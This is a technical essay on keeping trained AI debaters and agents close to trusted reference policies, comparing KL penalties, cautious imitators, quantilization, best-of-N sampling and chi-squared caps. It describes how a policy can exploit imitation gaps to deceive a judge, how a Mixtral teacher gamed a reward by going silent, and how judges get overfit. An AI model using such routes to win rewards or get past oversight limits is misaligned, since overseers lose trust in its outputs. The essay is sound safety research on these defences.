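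One hypothesis about the demonstrators is that they always argue honestly. A rival hypothesis is that they argue honestly until an opponent speaks in verse, and then say whatever wins. If no opponent in the demonstrations speaks in verse, both hypotheses fit equally well, however many demonstrations there are. If the exception takes 20 extra bits to describe, the rival keeps about a millionth of the honest hypothesis's weight. Once an opponent does speak in verse, a policy that follows the rival from then on adds at most about 20 · ln 2, or 13.9 nats, in total to its KL divergence from the imitation, provided that the honest hypothesis held nearly all the weight.

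### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 1 of Cohen and colleagues generalises this. Trusted people take the first actions in one long history that never resets. An agent then takes over and tries to maximise a utility function U, which gives each complete history a value between 0 and 1. The agent also uses the mixture to predict its environment. An event E is any set of histories, such as those in which the next action will probably send an email to the White House, and it is unprecedented if it has not happened before.

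Suppose an unprecedented event E happens, and choose any target value v below the best that the agent could expect. The theorem states that some policy has an expected value above v while its total divergence from the Bayesian imitator is at most

Δ · ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v · ξ(history so far)) + d.

The constant d covers the code that joins the pieces together. (The printed theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser limit in nats than the proof supports.)

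The proof uses a program that searches through possible policies until it finds one whose value exceeds v. This program is short even if the policy it finds is ingenious, because it only has to specify the goal, the target and the search. The third term in Δ appears because the program can only compute values multiplied by the probability of the history so far, so its target must be in that form.

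Splicing the search program onto any hypothesis ν about the demonstrators gives a new hypothesis that follows ν until E happens and then does whatever the search finds. The spliced hypothesis is at most Δ bits longer than ν, so its prior weight is at least 2^−Δ times as large. Both make identical predictions until E happens, so the evidence up to then leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. Since this is true for every ν, the spliced hypotheses together hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight when E happens.

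From that point, all the spliced hypotheses predict the same near-optimal behaviour. The mixture therefore gives any sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The logarithm of the probability ratio is then at most Δ · ln 2, and so is its average, the KL divergence.

The bound does not depend on how the demonstrators behaved. It also does not depend on how much time passes after E, because the policy adds to its KL divergence when it switches behavior, but adds almost nothing by continuing afterwards. And since KL divergence adds up over time, an agent could copy the imitator until a suitable event occurs and keep its whole KL budget for the switch.

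The theorem concerns high reward, and linking high reward to harm requires a further premise. Cohen and colleagues argue that near-maximal reward is often a bad sign, because the reward omits something its designers care about or because the surest way to keep it high is to seize control of it. In an oversight game, near-maximal reward means winning almost every verdict, including those an honest debater should lose because the judge is mistaken.

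Whether Δ · ln 2 is small depends on the length of the task and the scale of the reward. Cohen and colleagues call d small because it covers only a search tree, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But even 500 bytes of code is 4,000 bits, or about 2,800 nats. Spread over ten million tokens, that is less than 0.0003 nats per token, which a developer could easily miss. In a single debate with a reward between 0 and 1, a β of 0.05 would turn the same 2,800 nats into a penalty of about 140. Read literally, then, the theorem is a warning about long-lived agents with lifetime budgets. A short game is in danger only if a trained network can express bad behaviour much more compactly than a raw programming language can.

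### More demonstrations barely help

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound either. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so those still unprecedented take longer to describe and K(E) grows. Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest thing that happened to you for the first time last month with the simplest such thing in your second month of life.

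According to their Proposition 2, the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, it eventually falls below the logarithm of the logarithm of the time. The proof uses the event "the history is now exactly T steps long", which is always unprecedented when it occurs and is about as complex as the number T. This event can be simple even when T is enormous, because some enormous numbers have short descriptions, such as 10^(10^9), which is much easier to specify than most twenty-digit numbers.

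That proof allows the agent to wait for an event that may lie far beyond any realistic lifetime, but a similar argument works for ordinary lifetimes. A standard code describes a number n in about log₂ n + 2 · log₂ log₂ n bits, which is about 40 bits for a billion. So at each of the first billion steps, some event that has just happened for the first time has a complexity of at most about 40 bits, plus a constant. Within those steps, K(E) therefore never has to contribute more than about 28 nats beyond that constant, however many honest demonstrations the imitator has learned from. If a budget of 1,000 nats is too loose after a million demonstrations, it will probably still be too loose after a billion.

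Cohen and colleagues see a practical parallel in self-driving cars, whose developers have enormous datasets and still encounter unprecedented road conditions all the time.

### Mixtral and the silent teacher

To see whether a real model behaves like this, Cohen and colleagues used the pretrained base version of Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. A reinforcement-learning agent writes a teacher's side of a conversation, and the unmodified Mixtral writes the student's. After each student reply, a small classifier rates how positive the reply is from 0 to 1, and the agent receives that rating as its reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens. The reference policy is Mixtral writing the teacher's lines without any reinforcement learning.

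The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but couldn't tune it. Once the agent found a high-reward strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this also stopped the agent from learning anything useful. So they built a KL budget for the whole conversation into the agent's network. At each token, a trained layer proposes changes to Mixtral's probabilities and sets the fraction of the remaining budget to use. A numerical search then finds the blend of old and new probabilities whose KL divergence from Mixtral's equals that amount.

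During training they gradually raised the budget from zero to either 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the 10-nat agents because it earned much less reward than the others.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then gave empty replies, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth a reward of 0.5 each. The short turns left room for many such rewards, and the teacher made room for more by switching from double to single line spacing. Ten nats were too few to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but the teacher still used almost the whole budget moving towards silence, with moderate success. In both cases, a large part of the divergence came in the first few turns.

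The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations to 512 tokens and trained further with the same total budgets. Although this cut the average divergence per token, the teacher gave empty responses about as often as before with a budget of 10 nats and more often with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should track the total divergence.

GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, also compared transcripts in pairs. It preferred the untrained teacher to the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time.

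Cohen and colleagues argue that the fault lies in the imitation. They point out that 10 nats corresponds to a probability of about one in 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 of the conversations Mixtral learned from has a teacher who repeatedly gives no answer to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent is further from the people who wrote the training text than from the model that imitates them. But nobody counted such conversations. Web text contains blank worksheets and badly extracted transcripts, and if these explain the silence, Mixtral imitated its sources faithfully and the fault lies in the sources.

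In the theorem, the bad policy has a short description because it is near-optimal, whereas in the experiment, silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues therefore claim to have confirmed only the rest of the argument, that reinforcement learning can find a simple behaviour to which the imitator gives too much probability and then stay with it at a small KL penalty. They describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic. The experiment also did not compare familiar conversations with unprecedented ones, so it provides no direct evidence that novelty lowers the KL penalty for bad behaviour.

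### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues keep the KL divergence and change the imitator. They also consider total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to the same set of outcomes. A cap of 0.01 on this distance would let a policy move 1% of its probability to anything, including acts that the reference never performs. They prove that under such a cap, the only actions that become more likely are those with the highest expected value, even if the reference is the trusted policy itself. Under a KL limit, whatever is impossible for the reference remains impossible.

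The replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Its imitator maintains Bayesian weights over hypotheses but does not average their predictions. It ranks the hypotheses by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and those ranked above it. It then gives every action the lowest probability that any of the kept hypotheses assigns. Where these hypotheses disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and with the leftover probability the demonstrator chooses the action instead.

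In the toy example, a travel agent picks restaurant features for three fussy clients, and the imitator has about half a million hypotheses about her habits. At one point, the remaining hypotheses gave one recommendation probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11. Over 20 runs with roughly 12,300 client requests each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client quit.

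The benefit for a KL penalty follows in one line. If the true demonstrator is among the hypotheses that the imitator keeps, the lowest probability for any action cannot exceed the demonstrator's own. Lower reference probabilities mean larger divergences, so

KL(trained || cautious imitator) ≥ KL(trained || demonstrator).

A policy within a given budget of the cautious imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrator. The three-coin example shows that this is not true for an ordinary imitation. The true demonstrator always stays among the hypotheses with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is its prior weight. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". The cautious imitator excludes anything that a credible hypothesis rules out, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator excludes only what it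 has learned the demonstrator would never do.

This makes the anchor as good as the demonstrators, but no better. If honest people mislead a judge once in a million debates, a trained policy can learn to do so more often, and the inequality for deceptive responses still applies.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rare, because the cubed probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. The sum is at most |A| · α^−3 · (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of available actions. In the travel example, α was 10^−14, and with equal prior weights the limit is about 10^50. The actual runs made only a few hundred requests, which is far more encouraging, but the theorem gives no reason to expect so few in general. Their limit on bad events is also loose, because as an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the limit on its probability under the imitator falls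 only with the cube of a logarithm.

Nobody knows how to build this imitator at the scale of a language model. It must assign weights to a set of hypotheses that includes the true demonstrator, and no such set is available for real people. An ensemble of separately trained models might approximate the set, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where errors could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant possibility. Choosing α requires an estimate of w, and Cohen, Hutter and Nanda give no general guidance on estimating it. The imitator's probabilities may also be so low that no policy is close to it, in which case developers would have to let the trained agent decline to act.

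The later *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the reward instead of a KL penalty to make the agent cautious. The agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain and possibly a huge loss in an unprecedented situation. When its expected value drops to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. If L is at least 2^(K(E) + C), for some constant C, the agent never brings about the event E before a mentor does.

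Each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L that developers need. The agent is no more computable than the Bayesian imitator, and it treats good novelties like bad ones. Ebtekar and Cohen note that the agent may be unable to achieve outcomes that require performance beyond the mentors' ability. An honest argument that no human could have found might well be such an outcome.

### From ideal imitators to trained networks

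Language models do not store a list of weighted hypotheses, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Cohen and colleagues give two reasons to still take it seriously. First, supervised training minimises the same divergence, from the data to the model, that Bayesian imitation keeps small. Second, they regard Solomonoff induction as an idealisation of very careful, open-minded prediction, so a flaw in it should worry anyone whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded. They cite Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who attributes neural networks' success to an approximate preference for short programs. Ebtekar and Cohen cite several papers from 2024 and 2025 on the same simplicity bias.

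The proof does not carry over directly to networks trained in the ordinary way. It relies on hypotheses that match the demonstrators perfectly until some trigger and then change completely. Solomonoff induction includes all of these hypotheses because it includes every program, but ordinary training does not require a network to give each one any probability. A network trained on honest debates about thousands of questions might stay honest on the next question, however unusual.

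A sceptic might object that a reinforcement learner also has to extrapolate, because it must predict which actions will earn reward in situations it has never met. If it can do that, it is not obvious why an imitator could not extrapolate normal conduct equally well. One answer is that goals often generalise further than methods. A person can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria without being able to anticipate the steps that lead there, some of which may be unlike anything the person would have done. Debate is an extreme case, since a verdict means the same thing on any subject, while examples of honest argument exist only for subjects that somebody has debated.

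*How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a question on an online forum, asks whether limiting policy changes explains why language models produce fewer bizarre solutions than the game-playing systems of the 2010s. Several of the algorithms it lists limit only how far each update moves the policy from the previous version. They don't anchor the policy, because many small updates can still add up to a large change. One commenter suggests that the penalty mainly keeps sentences natural and puts little restraint on long-term plans, so a model can still write fluent paragraphs whose natural conclusion is to cheat. This is only an intuition, but it fits the Mixtral transcripts, where the agent used much of its budget to start the silence and little to keep it up.

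This suggests also testing an anchor on text at more than one scale. Once the silence has begun, each further empty line is unsurprising, but a one-sentence summary of the conversation would seem odd to anyone. The true demonstrators rarely hold such conversations, so their probabilities would automatically reflect that oddness. Developers could try adding a penalty on summaries of whole debates, but it would depend on another imitation, of how honest debates usually look in summary.

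The theorem rules out a general guarantee, since the gap remains even with ideal imitation and unlimited data. The experiment shows that one capable model had at least one route to strange behaviour that incurred only a small KL penalty. These results do not show that anchored debaters will lie, because nobody has measured how many such routes an honest-debate imitator would have or whether they would lead to deception.

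### Situations without honest demonstrations

Every debate is unprecedented in some detail, but most details take many bits to specify, so a hypothesis that honest people lie only about one particular bridge in one particular year would have negligible weight. The events that should concern developers are easy to describe but absent from any collection of vetted honest debates.

| Event | Why vetted debates would lack it | What could bring it about |
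|---|---|---|
| The opponent writes text posing as the judge | Human opponents seldom try it | Training of the opponent |
| Nobody can check the answer | Vetting requires somebody who can check | Using the game for its intended purpose |
| The debate runs longer than any demonstration | People tire and debates are expensive | A larger limit on speeches |
| A new model replaces the judge | The demonstrations addressed the old one | An upgrade by the developers |
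| The debater has just told a lie | Honest demonstrators don't tell any | One slip by the debater |

This is plausible, since in the experiments of Kenton and colleagues, Alice learned to write commentary as if it came from the judge. If an opponent does this, the novelty does not itself add to the debater's penalty, because only the debater's own speeches count towards its divergence.

Suppose that in this situation the imitator gives deceptive responses a probability of one in 33,000 (about 2^−15), while the honest debaters it imitates would never deceive. With rewards between 0 and 1, a KL penalty of weight β lets training raise a response's probability by at most a factor of exp(1/β). This keeps deception below 0.5% at β = 0.2 but allows up to 67% at β = 0.1. If developers could penalise divergence from the debaters themselves, the rate would be zero at any positive β.

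The last row of the table describes an old problem in imitation learning. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda recount a result of Ross and Bagnell about an imitator that errs at a rate ε in the situations its demonstrator meets. Over T steps, the imitator's total error can be as high as T² · ε, because after one mistake it may face situations that no demonstration covers. With an error rate of 0.1% and ten speeches, the total can reach 0.1, compared with 0.01 if mistakes didn't compound. An honest debater's data contain no examples of recovering from a lie, so the imitator may be least reliable just after telling one.

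Developers can deal with some of these events by adding demonstrations, such as debates in which an opponent poses as the judge and the honest debater calmly points it out. They can also test a reference by putting an event into the prompt and computing how much more probable a known deceptive reply becomes. Proposition 2 implies that the list of such events never ends, but only a few of them may occur during a short training run.

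The problem in the second row of the table is harder to fix, because nobody can fully vet an honest demonstration on a question whose answer nobody can check. Collecting more debates on easier questions does not remove the novelty of the uncheckable ones.

A debater anchored to a cautious imitator would ask for help when credible hypotheses about honest debaters disagree. A person would then say how an honest debater should continue, perhaps by conceding a point or admitting doubt. That is easier than knowing the right answer, so help might be available even on questions beyond the judge. But the hypotheses could disagree on almost every hard question, and if the debater asked for help each time, people would write most of the argument.

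## Capping probability ratios instead of penalising KL

A KL budget limits an average, so a policy can match the reference almost everywhere and use the whole budget to make one rare response thousands of times more likely. Developers could instead cap the probability ratio of every response. If no response may become more than 20 times as likely as it was under the reference, a lie with a one-in-a-million probability under the reference can have a probability of at most 20 in a million after training, however highly the judge scores it.

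### Quantilization

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a method of this kind and named it quantilization. Her motivating example, in the abstract reproduced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is an agent that is given the task of winning money on the stock market and pursues it without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer needs a reference policy, a reward and a fraction f. It ranks responses by reward, keeps the best ones that together make up a fraction f of the reference's probability, and samples from them in proportion to their probability under the reference. With f at 1 it copies the reference, and as f approaches zero it always picks the highest-scoring response the reference could give.

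Each response that the quantilizer keeps has probability ρ(x)/f, except that the one at the cut-off may get less. Every other response has probability zero. Write Q for the resulting policy, and let h(x) be any measure of harm that is never negative. Then

E_Q[h] = Σ Q(x) · h(x) ≤ (1/f) · Σ ρ(x) · h(x).

Expected harm therefore grows by a factor of at most 1/f. This limit doesn't depend on knowing h, so it covers tricks that nobody has thought of. It also holds for heavy-tailed errors. In the earlier Pareto example, the average error was 2, and no KL budget limited how far a policy could raise it. A ratio cap of 20 keeps the average to at most 8.9.

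In the earlier three-response example, the reference gave a hedged answer 70% of the time, a well-argued one 29% and a fabricated quotation 1%. A quantilizer with f = 0.3 drops the hedged answer, argues well 96.7% of the time and fabricates 3.3% of the time. The KL-penalised policy at β = 0.1 earned almost the same average reward from the judge, 0.81, but fabricated 18.5% of the time. The quantilizer fabricates less because it ignores how much the judge prefers the fabrication to the well-argued answer. But choosing f = 0.3 relied on the table's labels of which answers are honest. With f = 0.01, the quantilizer would always fabricate.

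### Best-of-N sampling as a cap

Developers already use a closely related method, best-of-N sampling. The reference model generates N responses to a prompt, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. That response can be deceptive only if at least one of the N is, which has probability at most N times the reference model's rate of deception.

The same cap applies to each individual response. In their *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) derive the exact probabilities, assuming that no two responses earn the same reward. Let F(x) be the probability that a draft from the reference earns no more than x does, and F⁻(x) the probability that it earns strictly less. Best-of-N returns x with probability

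F(x)^N − F⁻(x)^N.

The gap between F(x) and F⁻(x) is ρ(x), and neither exceeds 1, so this is at most N · ρ(x).

To find the KL divergence, let u be the fraction of the reference's responses that a given response beats. Under the reference, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N drafts has density N · u^(N−1), which is also its probability ratio. The average of ln u for the best draft is −1/N, so the average logarithm of the ratio is

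ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is only an upper bound. If the reference has two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, however large N is. But if no response has a probability above δ, the formula is off by at most 2N(N − 1)δ. For 20 drafts and a δ of one in a million, the error is less than 0.001 nats. Long answers usually meet this condition because any exact wording is very improbable. Short answers often don't, and the formula can then be far too high.

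The table assumes a reference model that deceives once in a million responses. The last column uses the earlier inequality for deceptive responses, applied to an arbitrary policy with the same KL divergence.

| N | KL divergence | Most deception under best-of-N | Most deception for any policy with that KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 nats | 0.0004% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 2.05 nats | 0.002% | 18% |
| 100 | 3.62 nats | 0.01% | 31% |
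| 1,000 | 5.91 nats | 0.1% | 48% |

At the same divergence, the arbitrary policy can deceive about 9,000 times as often as best-of-20. Best-of-20 is still an effective optimiser. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-N responses can beat the reference's up to N/(N + 1) of the time, which is about 95% for N = 20.

The last column shows a worst case, which the ideal KL-penalised policy avoids when β is large. With rewards between 0 and 1, that policy's probability ratios are capped at exp(1/β), or about 20 when β is 0.33. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) proves the corresponding limit for correct answers, so a model that almost never solved a problem before training gains little from it. Best-of-N's cap holds by construction, whereas a gradient-trained policy may stop far from the ideal optimum, where its ratios can exceed exp(1/β).

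Best-of-N doesn't help against deception that is already common. With the reference that fabricates 1% of the time, best-of-20 fabricates 18% of the time, about as often as the KL-penalised policy at β = 0.1.

The cap also limits deception to a multiple of the reference model's rate, and that model may imitate honest people imperfectly. In the earlier case, the imitator deceived once in 33,000 responses in a situation that its demonstrators never met. Best-of-20 could raise this to 0.06%, while a KL penalty with β at 0.1 allowed up to 67%. This protection is lost once log₂ N is about the number of bits needed to describe a bad policy. An imitator that favours simplicity assigns a probability of about one in a million to a bad policy that takes 20 bits to describe. If an agent chose the best of a million drafts, and the judge liked that policy most, the agent would follow it 63% of the time.

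It also matters whether the cap applies to each speech or to the whole debate. Suppose a debater gives ten speeches, each the best of 20 samples from the reference. If the reference lies in one speech in a million whatever the opponent has said, the debater lies in at most 200 debates in a million. But suppose a deception needs five steps, each in a different speech, and each step has probability 1/20 under the reference. Best-of-20 can raise the probability of each step to 64%, so the full deception can go from one debate in 3.2 million to about 11% of debates. A cap of 20 on the probability ratio for the whole debate would limit it to about six debates in a million.

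### Total variation and chi-squared

Total variation distance, which counts only how much probability a policy moves, is a worse anchor than KL. Chi-squared divergence is a better one. It is the average probability ratio, with responses drawn from the trained policy, minus one:

χ²(π || ρ) = E_π[ π(x)/ρ(x) ] − 1.

KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio, so making a response a million times likelier adds only 13.8 nats per unit of probability the trained model gives it, compared with a million under chi-squared, which averages the ratio itself.

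The table compares the measures by how far best-of-20 is from its reference on each one. For chi-squared, the distance comes from Mroueh's bound, (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), with N = 20. The last column gives the highest rate at which any policy within that distance could deceive, again assuming a reference that deceives once in a million responses.

| Measure | Distance of best-of-20 from the reference | Most deception within that distance |
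|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.81 | 81% |
| KL divergence | 2.05 nats | 18% |
| Chi-squared | 9.3 | 0.3% |
| Largest probability ratio | 20 | 0.002% |

Total variation does worst because it ignores how rare a response was under the reference. It does just as badly as a penalty. If the judge gives the lie 0.5 more reward than the honest answer, then for any β below 0.5 the optimal policy lies every time, however honest the reference is. KL at least accounts for rarity, through its logarithm.

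A penalty of β · χ² has a simple optimum. Setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives

π(x)/ρ(x) = 1 + (r(x) − r̄)/(2β),

where r̄ is the reference's average reward. (Where this would be negative, the policy drops the response, and the remaining ratios are then no larger than the formula gives.) The ratio grows in proportion to the reward, not exponentially. With rewards between 0 and 1, it cannot exceed 1 + 1/(2β), which is 11 at β = 0.05. The matching limit for a KL penalty was 490 million. In the earlier example, where the lie earned 0.5 more than the usual answer, the chi-squared penalty at this β allows six lies in a million responses. The KL penalty allowed 2.2%.

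Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, link chi-squared to true value. They call the reward that drives training a proxy, and they require only that it correlate with the true reward on the reference's own behaviour. Call this correlation c. Measure the gains in judge's reward and in true value in standard deviations under the reference. Then for any policy that never does what the reference cannot,

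gain in true value ≥ (1/c) · ( gain in judge's reward − √((1 − c²) · χ²) ).

The proof starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference. The judge's reward minus c times the true value then has mean 0 and variance 1 − c². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy shifts the mean of this difference by at most its standard deviation times √χ². Rearranging gives the theorem.

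Unlike the results on light-tailed errors, this theorem does not require the judge's errors to be independent of true value. But the guarantee is modest. Suppose the judge's scores are Gaussian under the reference and c is 0.8. Best-of-4 raises the judge's reward by 1.03 standard deviations, and the theorem guarantees a gain in true value of at least 0.44. Best-of-20 raises the judge's reward by 1.87, but the guaranteed gain falls to 0.05. If c is 0.7, the theorem guarantees only that best-of-20 is at most 0.44 standard deviations worse than the reference. Estimating c also requires true values for a sample of the reference's responses.

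For agents that act over many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply chi-squared to the occupancy measure, which records how often the agent reaches each situation and what it does there. They prove that penalising each action's divergence separately can never guarantee an improvement, whatever divergence it uses. In their simulation of diabetes care, one policy stayed close to the reference at each step, giving only slightly less insulin, yet the patient's glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. For a model that writes one answer to a prompt, the two approaches are the same.

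They trained policies in five simulated settings, with five random seeds for each combination of penalty and strength. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best strength.

| Setting | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
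| Glucose monitoring (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Chat model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |

Outside the chat setting, most of the improvement came from using occupancy, not from chi-squared. With KL on occupancy, the glucose result was −48.9, almost as good as the −47.6 with chi-squared. For the chat model, chi-squared's advantage over KL was 0.13, while the KL results varied by 0.27 between seeds. The "true" reward there was a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that training could exploit it too. They also chose the best penalty strength using the true reward, which developers of an oversight game could not do. But chi-squared worked across a wider range of strengths, which would matter more to those developers than the peak result.

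### Quantilized players in an image debate

In August 2026, researchers used quantilizers to vary how hard the players optimised in a new version of Irving and colleagues' pixel game. They divided each image into 36 cells, and the judge, a small classifier, saw only four. In the one-player version, which they called consultancy, an agent named what the image depicted and showed the four cells that best supported its answer. In the debate version, an opponent chose two of the four cells to lower the judge's confidence in that answer.

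A program, not a trained network, searched every possible play, including all 58,905 sets of four cells, and a quantilizer then picked at random from the top-ranked options. The players ranged from choosing cells at random to maximising perfectly. The experiments used three collections of images (handwritten digits, clothing and small photographs), each in its raw form and in a "whitened" form that hides the easiest statistical cues.

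The judge was first trained on random cells and then frozen. As optimisation rose from random to perfect, the consultant named the right class less often on all six datasets. The drop ranged from 3.1 percentage points on raw digits to 22.8 on whitened digits, where accuracy fell from 94.7% to 72.0%. Debate accuracy stayed nearly flat, and with perfect optimisation it was between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above its level with random cells.

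At full strength, debate beat consultancy by 4.8 to 22.9 points. But at its best setting, debate was never more than 2.9 points better than random cells. The researchers conclude that the opponent mostly kept the first player away from the rare sets of cells that fool the judge. A ratio cap also does this, and in this game a heavily randomised consultant with no opponent did almost as well as a debater.

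The researchers acknowledge that the result depends on several features of the game. Their base distribution made every set of cells equally likely, whereas Taylor's proposal starts from a trusted distribution. A uniform base works for cells because random cells are usually honest evidence about an image, but four random lines from a book would rarely help anyone answer a question about it. The researchers left the choice of answer unquantilized because a uniform base would have mixed in random labels. Each player also predicted the later moves perfectly, which no mediocre human player could do. When the researchers trained the judge on the plays that each protocol produced, no form of debate meaningfully beat consultancy.

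### Best-of-N self-play on coding questions

Arcadia Alignment, a group that studies scalable oversight, used best-of-N in 2026 as a cheap stand-in for debate training with language models. For each question, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This took about 52,500 calls and cost roughly $500 per question. The judge, the open model Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" when asked if the solution was correct, and its probability of "yes" was the score.

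Once every branch was scored, the researchers could calculate how often each player would pick each response under any N, without generating more text. They measured whether the selected solution was correct. The main experiments covered only 28 questions: ten programming problems from LiveCodeBench, with the rest being visual puzzles and formal proofs. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet 4.6 solved in 5% to 60% of attempts.

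Optimising the solution against the judge alone led to overfitting on programming, where the judge accepted more solutions but fewer were correct. On the puzzles, the same optimisation raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an unoptimised critic removed the overfitting on programming. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. To check whether longer transcripts explained the gains, the researchers let the proposer think for as many tokens as a full debate uses. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but not on proofs.

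Optimising the critic as well made no significant difference to overall accuracy. The small apparent gain on programming was indistinguishable from noise, based on bootstrap 95% confidence intervals. Stronger selection seemed to help on five of the ten programming questions, because it found critics that had worked out a concrete counterexample. It hurt accuracy on one question where even the best critics failed to find a counterexample. A follow-up analysis suggests that much of the benefit of extra critiques comes from averaging the judge's score over them, not from picking the harshest.

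The overfitting appeared even though best-of-20 cannot make any response more than 20 times as likely. The cap could not prevent it because Sonnet 4.6 already got at least 40% of its attempts at these questions wrong, and a 20-fold cap does not limit something that frequent. Best-of-N also treats each question separately, so it could not reveal a trick that works on the judge on any question. Arcadia Alignment lists this among the main differences from reinforcement learning.

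### Why training cannot easily enforce a cap

Best-of-N enforces its cap by drawing N samples from the reference model and choosing one. Building the same cap into a model's weights is much harder, and a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, calls training a quantilizer an open problem.

Common training algorithms clip probability ratios, but for a different purpose. Proximal policy optimisation compares the updated policy with its own previous version, one token at a time, and usually stops rewarding changes beyond a ratio of 1.2. This removes the incentive for larger changes but does not prevent them. Even a strict cap of 1.2 per token would allow a ratio of about 10^39 over a 500-token answer.

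*BandPO* (2026) replaces the fixed clip with the smallest and largest ratios that a token could have within a given divergence budget. With a KL budget of 0.1 nats, a token with probability one half can become at most 1.44 times as likely, while a token with probability one in a million can become about 12,000 times as likely. Such bounds are loosest for the rarest tokens, which an honesty cap most needs to restrain.

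A more basic difficulty is that training only uses the responses it samples. A lie with a probability of one in a million will probably never appear in 100,000 samples, so no penalty on sampled responses can directly reduce its probability. Each update also changes weights that all responses share, so the lie's probability may rise unobserved. Developers could instead train a model to imitate the output of best-of-N, as Meta did when it fine-tuned Llama 2, but the trained model can still give the rare lie more probability than best-of-N does.

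Developers can at least check each response x that a trained debater writes, because they can compute its probability under both the debater, π(x), and the reference, ρ(x). They could accept x with probability min(1, N · ρ(x)/π(x)) and otherwise return a fresh response from the reference. No response would then be more than N + 1 times as likely as under the reference. But harmless changes of style also affect the ratio, and their effects add up over the whole answer. If a 500-token answer diverges by 0.03 nats per token, it is about 3.3 million times as likely under the debater as under the reference, and with N at 20 this test would accept it about six times in a million.

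## Equilibria of zero-sum games in which both players pay a KL penalty

A KL penalty or a ratio cap limits how far one model can optimize a fixed reward. In an oversight game, the reward for a response also depends on an opponent that is still learning. A lie that wins early in training may lose once the critic learns to look for it, and a critic that never finds a lie may stop looking. To learn whether anchoring both players keeps them honest, developers need to know how both behave at equilibrium.

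### One penalised game, one equilibrium

Take two players with policies π₁ and π₂ and anchors ρ₁ and ρ₂. Let u(π₁, π₂) be player 1's average payoff, such as its chance of winning the judge's verdict. The game is zero-sum, so player 2's payoff is −u. (Kenton and colleagues score Bob by 1 − r instead, which adds a constant and changes no incentive.) With a KL penalty on both sides,

player 1 maximises u(π₁, π₂) − β · KL(π₁ || ρ₁),

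player 2 maximises −u(π₁, π₂) − β · KL(π₂ || ρ₂).

A KL-regularized equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player gains by changing alone, counting the penalties. Against a fixed opponent, each player faces the single-player problem solved earlier, so its best policy is its anchor reweighted by the exponential of its payoff:

π₁(x) = ρ₁(x) · exp(u(x, π₂)/β) / Z₁,

π₂(y) = ρ₂(y) · exp(−u(π₁, y)/β) / Z₂.

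Each formula contains the other player's policy, so an equilibrium is a pair of policies that satisfies both formulas. In a game with finitely many responses, a standard fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such pair exists.

There is also at most one. Suppose there were a second equilibrium, (σ₁, σ₂), and write K for a policy's KL divergence from its player's anchor. Each best reply is unique, so each player would do strictly worse by switching to its policy from the other equilibrium:

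u(π₁, π₂) − β · K(π₁) > u(σ₁, π₂) − β · K(σ₁)

−u(π₁, π₂) − β · K(π₂) > −u(π₁, σ₂) − β · K(σ₂)

u(σ₁, σ₂) − β · K(σ₁) > u(π₁, σ₂) − β · K(π₁)

−u(σ₁, σ₂) − β · K(σ₂) > −u(σ₁, π₂) − β · K(π₂)

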